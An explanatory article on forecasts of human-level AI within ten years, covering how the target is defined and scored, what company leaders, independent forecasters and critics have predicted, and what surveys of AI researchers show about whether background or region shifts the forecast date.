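# Forecasts of human-level AI within ten years: who makes them, and whether their background predicts their accuracy

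## What is forecast, and how a forecast is scored

Human-level AI means one or more machines that match people at most or all cognitive work. People now usually call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. Forecasters have tried for decades to predict when it will arrive, and some, including leaders of AI companies, now expect it within ten years.

The people who make these forecasts have very different training, and some critics think the training matters a good deal. One claim is that forecasters with a background in computer science go wrong because they know too little about the brain. This claim raises the question of whether people with different backgrounds give different dates, and the separate question of whether background affects accuracy. A survey can answer the first question. If it found, for example, that computer scientists said 2035 on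 average and neuroscientists said 2070, it would show that the groups differ, but not which was closer to the truth. Answering the second question requires a way to score forecasts, which is harder than it seems for human-level AI.

### Three definitions of the target

People who give different dates for human-level AI are often predicting different events. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), a page by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of two AI researchers. Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean that a machine processes information on roughly the same principles as a person, even if its behaviour and abilities differ. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI would do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do them. A questionnaire that asked only for a year would have recorded both answers as forecasts of the same event.

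Later surveys use more careful wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers that 2,778 AI researchers gave in October 2023 to questions about two targets. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines can do every task without help, and do it better than human workers and at lower cost. Full automation of labour arrives when engineers could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were told to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to think about what is feasible rather than what anyone would adopt.

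A third definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts from industry, academia and policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described a panel of 339 experts. LEAP also includes superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The 2026 definition of AGI, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), has a narrower scope and a looser limit on cost.

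| | HLMI | Full automation of labour | AGI (LEAP, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | Every occupation | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Human standard | Human workers | Human workers | The 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 performance |
| Physical work | Included | Included | Left out |
| Cost | Below that of human workers | Below that of human workers | Up to five times that of equivalent human labour |
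| State of the technology | Feasible | Feasible | On sale |

Imagine that a company sells a system for office work. In every desk occupation it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on 95% of the tasks, and it costs twice as much to run as the person would cost to employ. This is AGI under the LEAP definition. It is not HLMI, because it cannot wire a house or perform surgery, still fails at some desk work, and costs more than the worker it replaces. It also falls short of full automation of labour, since electricians and surgeons still do work that no machine can do. Conversely, a laboratory might have software and robots that do everything better and more cheaply than people, but not release them. That would be HLMI, because HLMI is about feasibility, but it would not be AGI in the LEAP sense, because nobody could buy it.

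Even a single announcement can contain more than one target. A footnote in the institute's post describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition sets a higher standard of skill than the post's other definition and omits its limit on cost.

HLMI and full automation of labour, by contrast, look like nearly the same event. An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation. Yet respondents put full automation of labour about seventy years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they mention some possible reasons. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The labour question came after questions about four particular jobs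 (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and about an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. If wording and order can change answers that much, a difference between two professions' forecasts means little unless we know that both answered the same question.

Professions may also differ in what they usually forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three stages: the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it; its use in widespread products; and its measurable effects on society. According to the report, computer scientists typically forecast the first stage and economists the last. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045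 may therefore both be right. Their dates differ because their backgrounds led them to forecast different stages, and they may still agree about everything the machines can do.

### The forms a forecast takes

A forecast such as "human-level AI by 2035" is hard to interpret because it gives a date without a probability. AI Impacts pointed out that one person may "predict" the year by which the event is more likely than not, and another the year by which it is almost certain. If a researcher gives human-level AI a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, a headline could report any of those years as her prediction.

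A median year removes the ambiguity. For one person, it is the year by which they give the event a 50% chance; for a group, the median forecast is the middle answer. The median is easy to confuse with the mode, which is the single most likely year. A forecaster might think 2028 more likely than any other year but not reach 50% until 2033, because much of the remaining probability is spread over many later years. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had to explain the distinction in a January 2026 post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group corrected several newspaper accounts of its forecasts and conceded that it had not reported the relevant modes and medians very prominently.

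A fuller forecast gives probabilities for several dates. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they will, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates depend on that assumption, a person who held exactly these views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (80% of 75%). That person's unconditional median would fall between those years.

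Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked for a number of years or a probability. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of their respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. They asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both questions measure how the probability of HLMI rises over time, but the first half gave a 50% chance within 17 years and the second half within 34.

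A percentage is also not always a probability. LEAP asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most closely resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The average answer was 23%, and the first version of the report by Murphy and colleagues presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, the institute changed the wording, according to an update on the page *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The difference is large because there were only three scenarios, so someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would also be certain that another scenario would get more votes.

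Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and it does not arrive. The forecaster gave that outcome an 80% chance, so it does not prove the forecast wrong. It is some evidence for this forecaster over one who had said 80%, because the second forecaster gave the same outcome only a 20% chance. It cannot show that 20% was the right number, as opposed to 5% or 30%. Similarly, a median year that passes without the event does not prove a forecast wrong, because half of all median years should pass this way if forecasters judge the odds correctly.

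### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

Grading a forecast requires a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding what happened. A forecast resolves when it can be judged right or wrong under that rule. Many public predictions never resolve. *Predictions Ranking Methodology* tried to check 65 expert predictions about AI and law that *The National Law Review* had published for 2025, which contained 141 separate claims. None came with a probability, a concrete deadline or a criterion for checking it, and many were so vague that they could hardly turn out wrong.

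At the other extreme is an early version of Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a question on a public forecasting site. There a single unified system counts as AGI if it can do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which it must converse like a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of language understanding and common sense;
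- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. Checking this requires forecasts of many separate events whose outcomes are known. A hundred people who each give human-level AI a 20% chance by 2036 provide only one test, because their forecasts all depend on the same outcome.

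Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A good forecaster also gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls this "resolution", which is confusing because the word also refers to settling a question.

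The Brier score reflects both virtues in one number. For each question one takes the probability *p* that the forecaster gave and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible result, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Here are two invented forecasters on four invented questions:

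| Question | Outcome | Anna's forecast | Anna's squared gap | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes (1) | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 2 | No (0) | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 3 | Yes (1) | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 4 | No (0) | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Average | | | **0.095** | | **0.204** |

Ben was closer than Anna on three of the four questions but has the worse score, because the penalty for his one confident mistake was larger than Anna's total penalty for caution.

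Squaring the error also means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 20% chance, an answer of 20% gives an expected score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. An answer of 0% gives 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0² = 0.20, which is worse. In general, for a belief *q* and an answer *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

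### Direct and indirect evidence of accuracy

These scoring methods cannot yet be applied to forecasts of human-level AI because, as Sarma and colleagues noted in 2026, no AGI forecasts have resolved. Many of the forecast dates are decades away, but waiting will not be enough, because there is no common rule for resolution. Metaculus relied on four tests, and LEAP relies on the future opinion of its own panel. The definitions of HLMI and full automation of labour concern what engineers *could* build, which may be hard to establish if nobody builds it. A forecaster could be right under one of these rules and wrong under another in the same year.

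Forecasts of human-level AI whose dates have passed still provide some direct evidence of forecasters' accuracy. For the older forecasts, the details of the definition hardly matter, because a forecast of human-level AI by 1985 was wrong under any definition. But so far this evidence can only identify people who named a date too early. Someone who says "not before 2100" cannot be proved wrong unless human-level AI arrives before then, so they keep a clean record whether or not they know anything about the subject.

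Indirect evidence comes from shorter-term questions, such as whether an AI system will reach a certain score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) by a certain year. Enough of these questions resolve within a few years, some yes and some no, to compare groups of forecasters. For instance, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts that superforecasters and domain experts (people with professional knowledge of the subject) made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

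The weakness of using short-term forecasts to judge long-term ones is that a person may be well calibrated on next year's test scores but poorly calibrated on a vague event decades away, as Sarma and colleagues warn. The benchmarks can also be flawed. In one experiment they cite, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in a widely used knowledge test 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data. In such a case, a forecaster can correctly predict a score that is a poor guide to what the system can do.

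AI researchers know the technology and superforecasters are good at forecasting, but neither group necessarily has the other's expertise. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise against the other in forecasts of AGI.

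## Who now expects human-level AI within ten years

The heads of several AI companies, some independent forecasters and the crowd on Metaculus all expect human-level AI, or something like it, before the end of 2036. Some of their dates are for AGI, others are for superintelligence, which usually means AI that far surpasses people, and one well-known date is for a machine that writes software. Nobody can yet say whose forecast deserves the most weight, so we first need to establish what each forecaster said, when, and what would prove them right.

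### Company leaders

Demis Hassabis, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and co-founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expects AGI within two to three years, or by late 2028 to late 2029. He uses AGI to mean a machine that can do everything the human mind can do, according to *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, a *Wall Street Journal* magazine profile republished by Mint.

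Hassabis means this literally. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that AGI would have to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, invent a new genre of art, and have the physical skill of an athlete. He called existing systems "nowhere near" this standard and put AGI five to ten years away, according to a transcript in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026). The October definition mentions only cognition. In January Hassabis thought robotics was still "way off", so if he has dropped the physical requirement, part of the change in his date may come from an easier target.

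He has also proposed a test, though reports of it differ. According to the Free Press Journal (2026), developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives the cut-off as 1901 and the goal as Einstein's 1905 discoveries. If someone runs the test, either version could show fairly clearly whether the forecast has failed.

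In January Hassabis told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI would probably need one or two big innovations beyond larger versions of existing systems. He mentioned continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience after training), better memory and long-term planning. Past trends don't show when someone will make these breakthroughs, so his near date for AGI rests partly on his judgement of the research, some of which outsiders can't see.

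In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would become better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in 2026 or 2027. A second-hand report of his Davos remarks that month, in the Free Press Journal, gives the forecast as two to three years, which would run to January 2028. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "powerful AI", by which he means "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", is likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two, which would be mid-2027 to mid-2028. Scaling laws are the regularities that link the computing power used to build a model to its abilities. If powerful AI has not arrived by then, critics will have to show that the scaling laws held before they can call him wrong.

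Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, now talks mostly about superintelligence. In December 2025 he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by" unnoticed, and he proposed forecasting superintelligence instead. He described it as a system that does jobs such as president, company head or laboratory director better than the best people in the world. Spider's Web's *Twórca ChatGPT odpływa. „Nie odkryliście mojego geniuszu* (2025) reported that he considered superintelligence still very far off.

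In a speech in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Altman said that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", as Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* reported. The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026) reported his view that superintelligence would, at some point in its development, outperform the heads of many companies and do better research than the best scientists. "Many companies" is a lower bar than his earlier one, the best company head in the world, and "early versions" lowers it further. Altman added that he could be wrong. On 1 December 2026 he predicted that progress would accelerate again in 2027, but Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) gives no date from him for AGI or superintelligence.

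Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, gave at least three forecasts in the summer and autumn of 2026:

- In July he told *The Economist* that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years, so in about 2031, according to Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (2026).
- On 31 August he wrote that AI would do anything digital "at a superhuman level by the end of next year". He excluded work that requires "shaping atoms". Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, reproduced the post.
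- In September, as Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, reported, he said that AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest.

A system that outperforms everyone at a computer but can't repair a pipe would fulfill the August forecast but not the September one. Musk gave no probability for any of the three forecasts.

### Independent forecasters and the crowd

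The AI Futures Project publishes probabilities and explains how it gets them. The first milestone in its model is an automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AGI, which the project defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is a later milestone. Quoting the date for the coder as the date for AGI therefore makes the forecast seem earlier than it is.

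The simplest form of the project's 2026 method uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes it has a constant doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from the summer of 2026, this gives a date of spring 2028 for the automated coder.

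The result depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. Staff at Anthropic reported an uplift of about 4 in an internal survey, while Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives log₂(19/3) ≈ 2.7 doublings and an automated coder in the autumn of 2027. An uplift of 1.04 gives log₂(19/0.04) ≈ 8.9 doublings and a date in the spring of 2030. The project's full model is more elaborate, but Brendan Halstead, one of the project's forecasters, still thought it too confident. He lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%.

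All the project's forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption matters more than it would have a year earlier, because in September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow how fast they advance their models. If they do, the arrival of an automated coder later than forecast won't show that the forecast was wrong.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, gives the forecast "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to judge whether it was right.

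Metaculus has written rules for what counts as general AI. On 26 July 2026, its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system, a harder target, in October 2032. Their date for weakly general AI had moved later since 2025. Both dates are far earlier than the LEAP experts' median of 2050, though LEAP defines AGI differently.

### People who expect a longer wait

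Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and former chief AI scientist at Meta, doubts that the current kind of system will lead to human-level AI. He has argued for years that a model trained mainly on text does not learn how the physical world behaves and so can't plan well in it. If he is right, human-level AI will work on different principles, so the rapid progress of language models is weak evidence of when it will arrive.

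Hassabis agrees with part of this. According to Hindustan Times, both men questioned at the February summit in India whether current architectures can reach AGI. But Hassabis had told Kantrowitz a month earlier that he did not think large language models were a dead end. He was sure that such models would be a key component of AGI, and unsure only whether they would be enough alone. He therefore thinks existing systems may need additions, while LeCun thinks they need to be replaced. Replacing them would probably take longer, but we can't tell how much longer from LeCun's argument, because it is about method and someone could find the right method next year.

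Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. One of his reasons is that today's AI agents can't keep learning as an employee does. Another comes from his work on self-driving cars, which worked in demonstrations many years before they provided any useful service. He considers that job unfinished because the fleets are small and people still assist the cars remotely, and he expects AI to move just as slowly from demonstration to reliable product in other fields. Karpathy often appears in these debates as a sceptic, but his date of roughly 2035 is still within ten years.

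Marcus is more scathing, but his stated forecast is also compatible with human-level AI by 2036. In his piece on Hassabis, he made a confident claim about the next few years, "We won't see AGI this decade", and endorsed the reasons Hassabis had given in January. He also said he entirely agreed with the view Hassabis held in January, when Hassabis's window for AGI ran from 2031 to 2036.

His evidence is that machines still make things up and can't do what the most capable people do, such as write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. In late 2024 he listed ten challenges for AI, and on 2 September 2026 he judged that it had solved approximately none of them. In late November 2026, the blogger Zvi reported in the newsletter *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This is hard to reconcile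 with the idea that AI is nowhere near the level of exceptional people. But the standard Hassabis set in January, which Marcus shares, was to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, and Hassabis called this much harder than solving one. Zvi also wrote in the same newsletter that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at prose.

### How the dates moved from 2023 to 2026

A forecaster who says "five years away" every year moves the predicted date one year later each time. Such revisions are easier to see when forecasts are given as calendar years.

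| Forecaster and target | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis: AGI | June 2025: perhaps 50% within 5 to 10 years (2030–2035) | October 2026: 2 to 3 years (2028–2029) | Earlier |
| Amodei: AI better than almost everyone; later "powerful AI" | January 2025: 2026 or 2027 | June 2026: 1 to 2 years (2027–2028), if scaling laws hold | About one year later |
| Altman: superintelligence | December 2025: very far off | February 2026: early versions in "a couple of years" (2028) | Earlier |
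| Musk: AI smarter than any one person | April 2024: around the end of 2025 | August 2026: end of 2027, digital work only | Two years later |
| Musk: AI beyond all people combined | April 2024: five years (2029) | July 2026: around five years (2031) | Two years later |

Musk moved the dates in his two forecasts later by almost exactly the time that had passed. The later versions sound as urgent as the earlier ones, and a reader who saw only the newest would not know that he had changed the date.

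Hassabis, by contrast, moved his forecast earlier, mostly in 2026. In June 2025 he gave human-level AI a 50% chance, the only probability among his forecasts here, according to Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he was still saying five to ten years in December 2025. He repeated that range in January. By about the start of June he was saying 2030, give or take a year, and by October 2028 or 2029. Between January and October, the middle of his range moved from about 2033 to early 2029.

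Hassabis himself has made the change sound smaller. In April 2026 he said that there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years, and that this matched a prediction from 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg expected it to take 20 years. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him as saying "we're pretty much on track". Legg's prediction points to 2030, which agrees with what Hassabis said in April but falls outside both his January window, which began later, and his October window, which ends earlier.

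Independent forecasters also changed direction. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved his later in 2025, while the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. The more common pattern among people who publish dates repeatedly was to move them earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. Their definitions of human-level AI vary, and some changed definition between forecasts, so the directions of these shifts are more reliable than their sizes.

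One would expect forecasts to move back and forth like this if forecasters were responding to news. A long run of revisions in the same direction would be more worrying, because someone who expects to name an earlier date next year already has a reason to name it now. Hassabis's remark that he is "updating nearer and nearer" may therefore mean that he has been reacting too slowly, or that he has had several pieces of surprising news in a row. The revisions show what persuades these forecasters, but they can't show whether the newest date is better than the old one.

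### What forecasters stand to gain

Companies that build AI need to raise enormous sums, and investors will pay more if they think human-level AI is near. In November 2026 Amodei said in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than ten years. Anthropic was preparing to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, to raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. OpenAI had raised more than $122 billion in a year and was preparing its own share listing, according to DT Next's *High-wire act* in April. Marcus accuses Musk of making forecasts that are always wrong in the direction that raises his share prices. Even Hassabis, whose employer also sells AI, objected in January to the use of AGI as a marketing term, after an interviewer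 brought up Altman's "whooshed by" remark.

An early date can also serve as a warning. Tom's Guide reports that Hassabis acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. If preparing too late is much worse than preparing too early, a sensible person may honestly talk mainly about the early end of the range. But listeners may then mistake a date the speaker thinks possible for the one the speaker thinks most likely.

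Extreme forecasts of either kind attract more attention. Marcus complains that journalists repeat company heads' predictions without checking their track records. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) makes a similar complaint about warnings of catastrophe. He thinks some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensationalist social media accounts. People who write newsletters debunking AI also need readers, so they have an incentive to make extreme forecasts too.

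The doubters have reputations to protect, and some have money at stake. Marcus has spent years arguing that language models have deep limits, so human-level AI in 2028 would embarrass him. LeCun left Meta and founded a company developing a different kind of AI, which will find investors more easily if they doubt language models. The AI Futures Project also has a stake in the reputation of *AI 2027*. Its forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers for their model that fit what they already believed.

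Forecasters on every side have incentives, but a motive alone is not enough reason to dismiss a forecast. Suppose a reader gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years, then hears a company head predict that it will. If the company head has nothing to gain, and would make this prediction with a probability of 90% if AGI were that close and 30% if it were not, the reader's probability should rise to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43%. If the company is raising money, and its head would make the prediction with a probability of 80% even if AGI were not that close, the same calculation gives about 22%, still slightly above the original 20%.

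The incentive removes nearly all of the prediction's value as evidence, which returns the reader to their original estimate of about 20% but gives them no reason to go lower. The prediction would count against early AGI only if company heads were more likely to make it when AGI was far away. This could happen if, for instance, a company talked up AGI to hide that its research had stalled, but a critic would need evidence of that as well as of the motive.

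A financial motive is therefore a good reason to look for other evidence of what a forecaster believes, such as whether they held the belief before they could profit from it. Amodei told a friend in 2007 that the Singularity, the moment when AI surpasses the human brain, would come by 2040, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*, which cites the *New York Times*. He had no AI company to finance then, so fundraising can't explain why he takes the idea seriously. It could still have influenced his change of date from 2040 to 2027 or 2028.

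Statements that go against the speaker's interest also deserve extra weight. In April Hassabis called AI "a bit overhyped" in the short term. In August 2026 Altman admitted that he had overestimated how quickly AI would change the world. After the release of GPT-4 in 2023 he had expected an upheaval in the software industry, but he told his interviewer he had underestimated the inertia of companies and people, according to *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) on the Chinese site 虎嗅网. His admission concerned AI's effects on the economy, though, and he did not extend it to AI's future capabilities.

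A bet would test more directly whether a forecaster believes the forecast, because one who doesn't should expect to lose money. Marcus says that he offered Musk a million-dollar bet against the 2024 forecast and another against the 2026 one, and that Musk replied to neither. This is weak evidence of what Musk believes, because a million dollars is a trivial amount to him and he may not have wanted to give Marcus publicity.

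## Surveys: whether a respondent's field changes the date

Company heads and famous critics are a poor sample of expert opinion, because journalists quote people who are prominent or provocative. Surveys put the same question to many less prominent people. The largest surveys cover only AI researchers, who generally expect human-level AI later than company heads do. Smaller surveys that compare professions mostly find differences of a few years, or differences too small to distinguish from chance. Changing the wording of the question affects the forecasts much more than the respondent's profession does.

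### The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. The first survey became the 16th "most discussed" paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Each time, the organisers e-mailed people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For the next two surveys they added three more conferences and a journal.

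| Survey taken | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| June–August 2022 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues. The 2016 response rate comes from the original paper on that survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018). The figures for the last survey come from Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site. AI Impacts published that survey only in September 2026, so the responses predate nearly two years of rapid progress.

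Between 2016 and 2022 the date for HLMI moved by one year. It then moved by 13 years in about fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by another five years by the end of 2024. The wider range of venues doesn't explain the jump in 2023, because researchers from the two original conferences and researchers from the added venues gave dates only about three months apart.

Researchers expected HLMI to take 45 years from the survey date in 2016 and 18 years in 2024. The later forecast is still well beyond ten years, but researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

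Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To get these dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The result is not quite the group's median answer. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 70%, a 50% and a 5% chance by 2045. The middle researcher's median year is 2045, but the average probability for that year is only about 42%, so the group's date is later. People who answer "never" also make the date later. If a tenth of respondents do so, the others must reach an average of about 56% before the whole group reaches 50%.

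Low response rates are a more obvious worry, since people who expect HLMI soon might be keener to answer a survey about it. In 2023 the organisers paid respondents $50 and said in the invitation only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. They also looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who answered and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as common among those who answered as among those who didn't. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

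The shortage of people from Asia can't have moved the result much. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they made up about 39% of those who gave a date and a region. If their true share was 39% divided by 0.84, or about 46%, the correction is roughly 7% of 11 years, which is less than a year. (This treats people who live in Asia and people who studied there as the same group, which is only approximately true.)

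A check of this kind works only for traits that the organisers could look up. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found its names. If these staff make up 5% of all AI researchers, none of them answered, and all of them are certain of HLMI within a few years, adding them would raise the average probability near the middle of the curve by two to three percentage points. In the 2023 results the average rose by about two points a year between 2027 and 2047, so the date for AI researchers as a whole would move a year or two earlier. Missing company staff may explain why surveys contain few very early forecasts, but not why AI researchers as a whole say 2042 when company heads say 2028.

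Another limit is that most respondents, though experts on AI, had not specialised in the question of when HLMI would arrive. In 2023 only 7.6% said that they had previously given it "a great deal" of thought.

### Tasks and occupations

In each of the four surveys, researchers put full automation of labour more than half a century after HLMI, although the two look like nearly the same event. The organisers gave most questions to random subsets of respondents, so the question about labour is unlikely to have gone to more cautious people. The gap also fell from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024, although the logical relation between the two targets did not change.

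Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume undisrupted science, but that can't explain a gap this large unless they thought a disaster very likely when they answered the other question. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' dates for two single occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, also came after their date for HLMI, so the inconsistency appears even when respondents consider one particular job. Perhaps, though this is only a guess, they picture the hardest parts of a whole career when they read "surgeon" and something more like a list of exercises when they read "every task".

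Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly, by asking researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same rate, the typical area would reach human level in 19 years. This is close to the same survey's 24 years for HLMI and far from its 93 years for full automation of labour, which is some reason to think the HLMI answers are closer to what researchers believe about their own work. The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody knows how many areas must reach human level before machines can do everything.

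### Differences among AI researchers

The AI Impacts surveys asked all kinds of AI researchers the same questions, and the clearest difference in their answers is geographical. In 2016, according to Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, respondents from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years and those from North America in 74. In 2022 and 2023, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia also gave significantly earlier dates than those with undergraduate degrees from North America.

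Seniority and reputation appear to matter less. Neither the 2016 nor the 2023 survey found that a researcher's number of citations or time in the field was significantly related to their date for HLMI. However, the 2023 comparison divided respondents into four groups by experience and four by citations, with only 36 to 65 people in each, and forecasts varied so widely that it could easily have missed a difference of several years.

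The surveys don't explain the effect of region, which might come from national attitudes to technology, differences in age or subfield, or something else. But the effect can distort comparisons between professions. Suppose a researcher compares the AI authors in the 2023 survey with neuroscientists who all took their first degrees in North America or Europe. About 39% of the AI authors came from a group that gives dates 11 years earlier, so the AI authors' average would be about four years earlier than the neuroscientists' even if knowing about the brain made no difference.

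### Philosophers, AGI researchers and other academics

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom compared communities in an early survey, conducted in 2012 and 2013 and published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked respondents by what year there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They called this HLMI, but it is an easier target than HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys, which requires machines to do every task, and at lower cost than people.

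| Group | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
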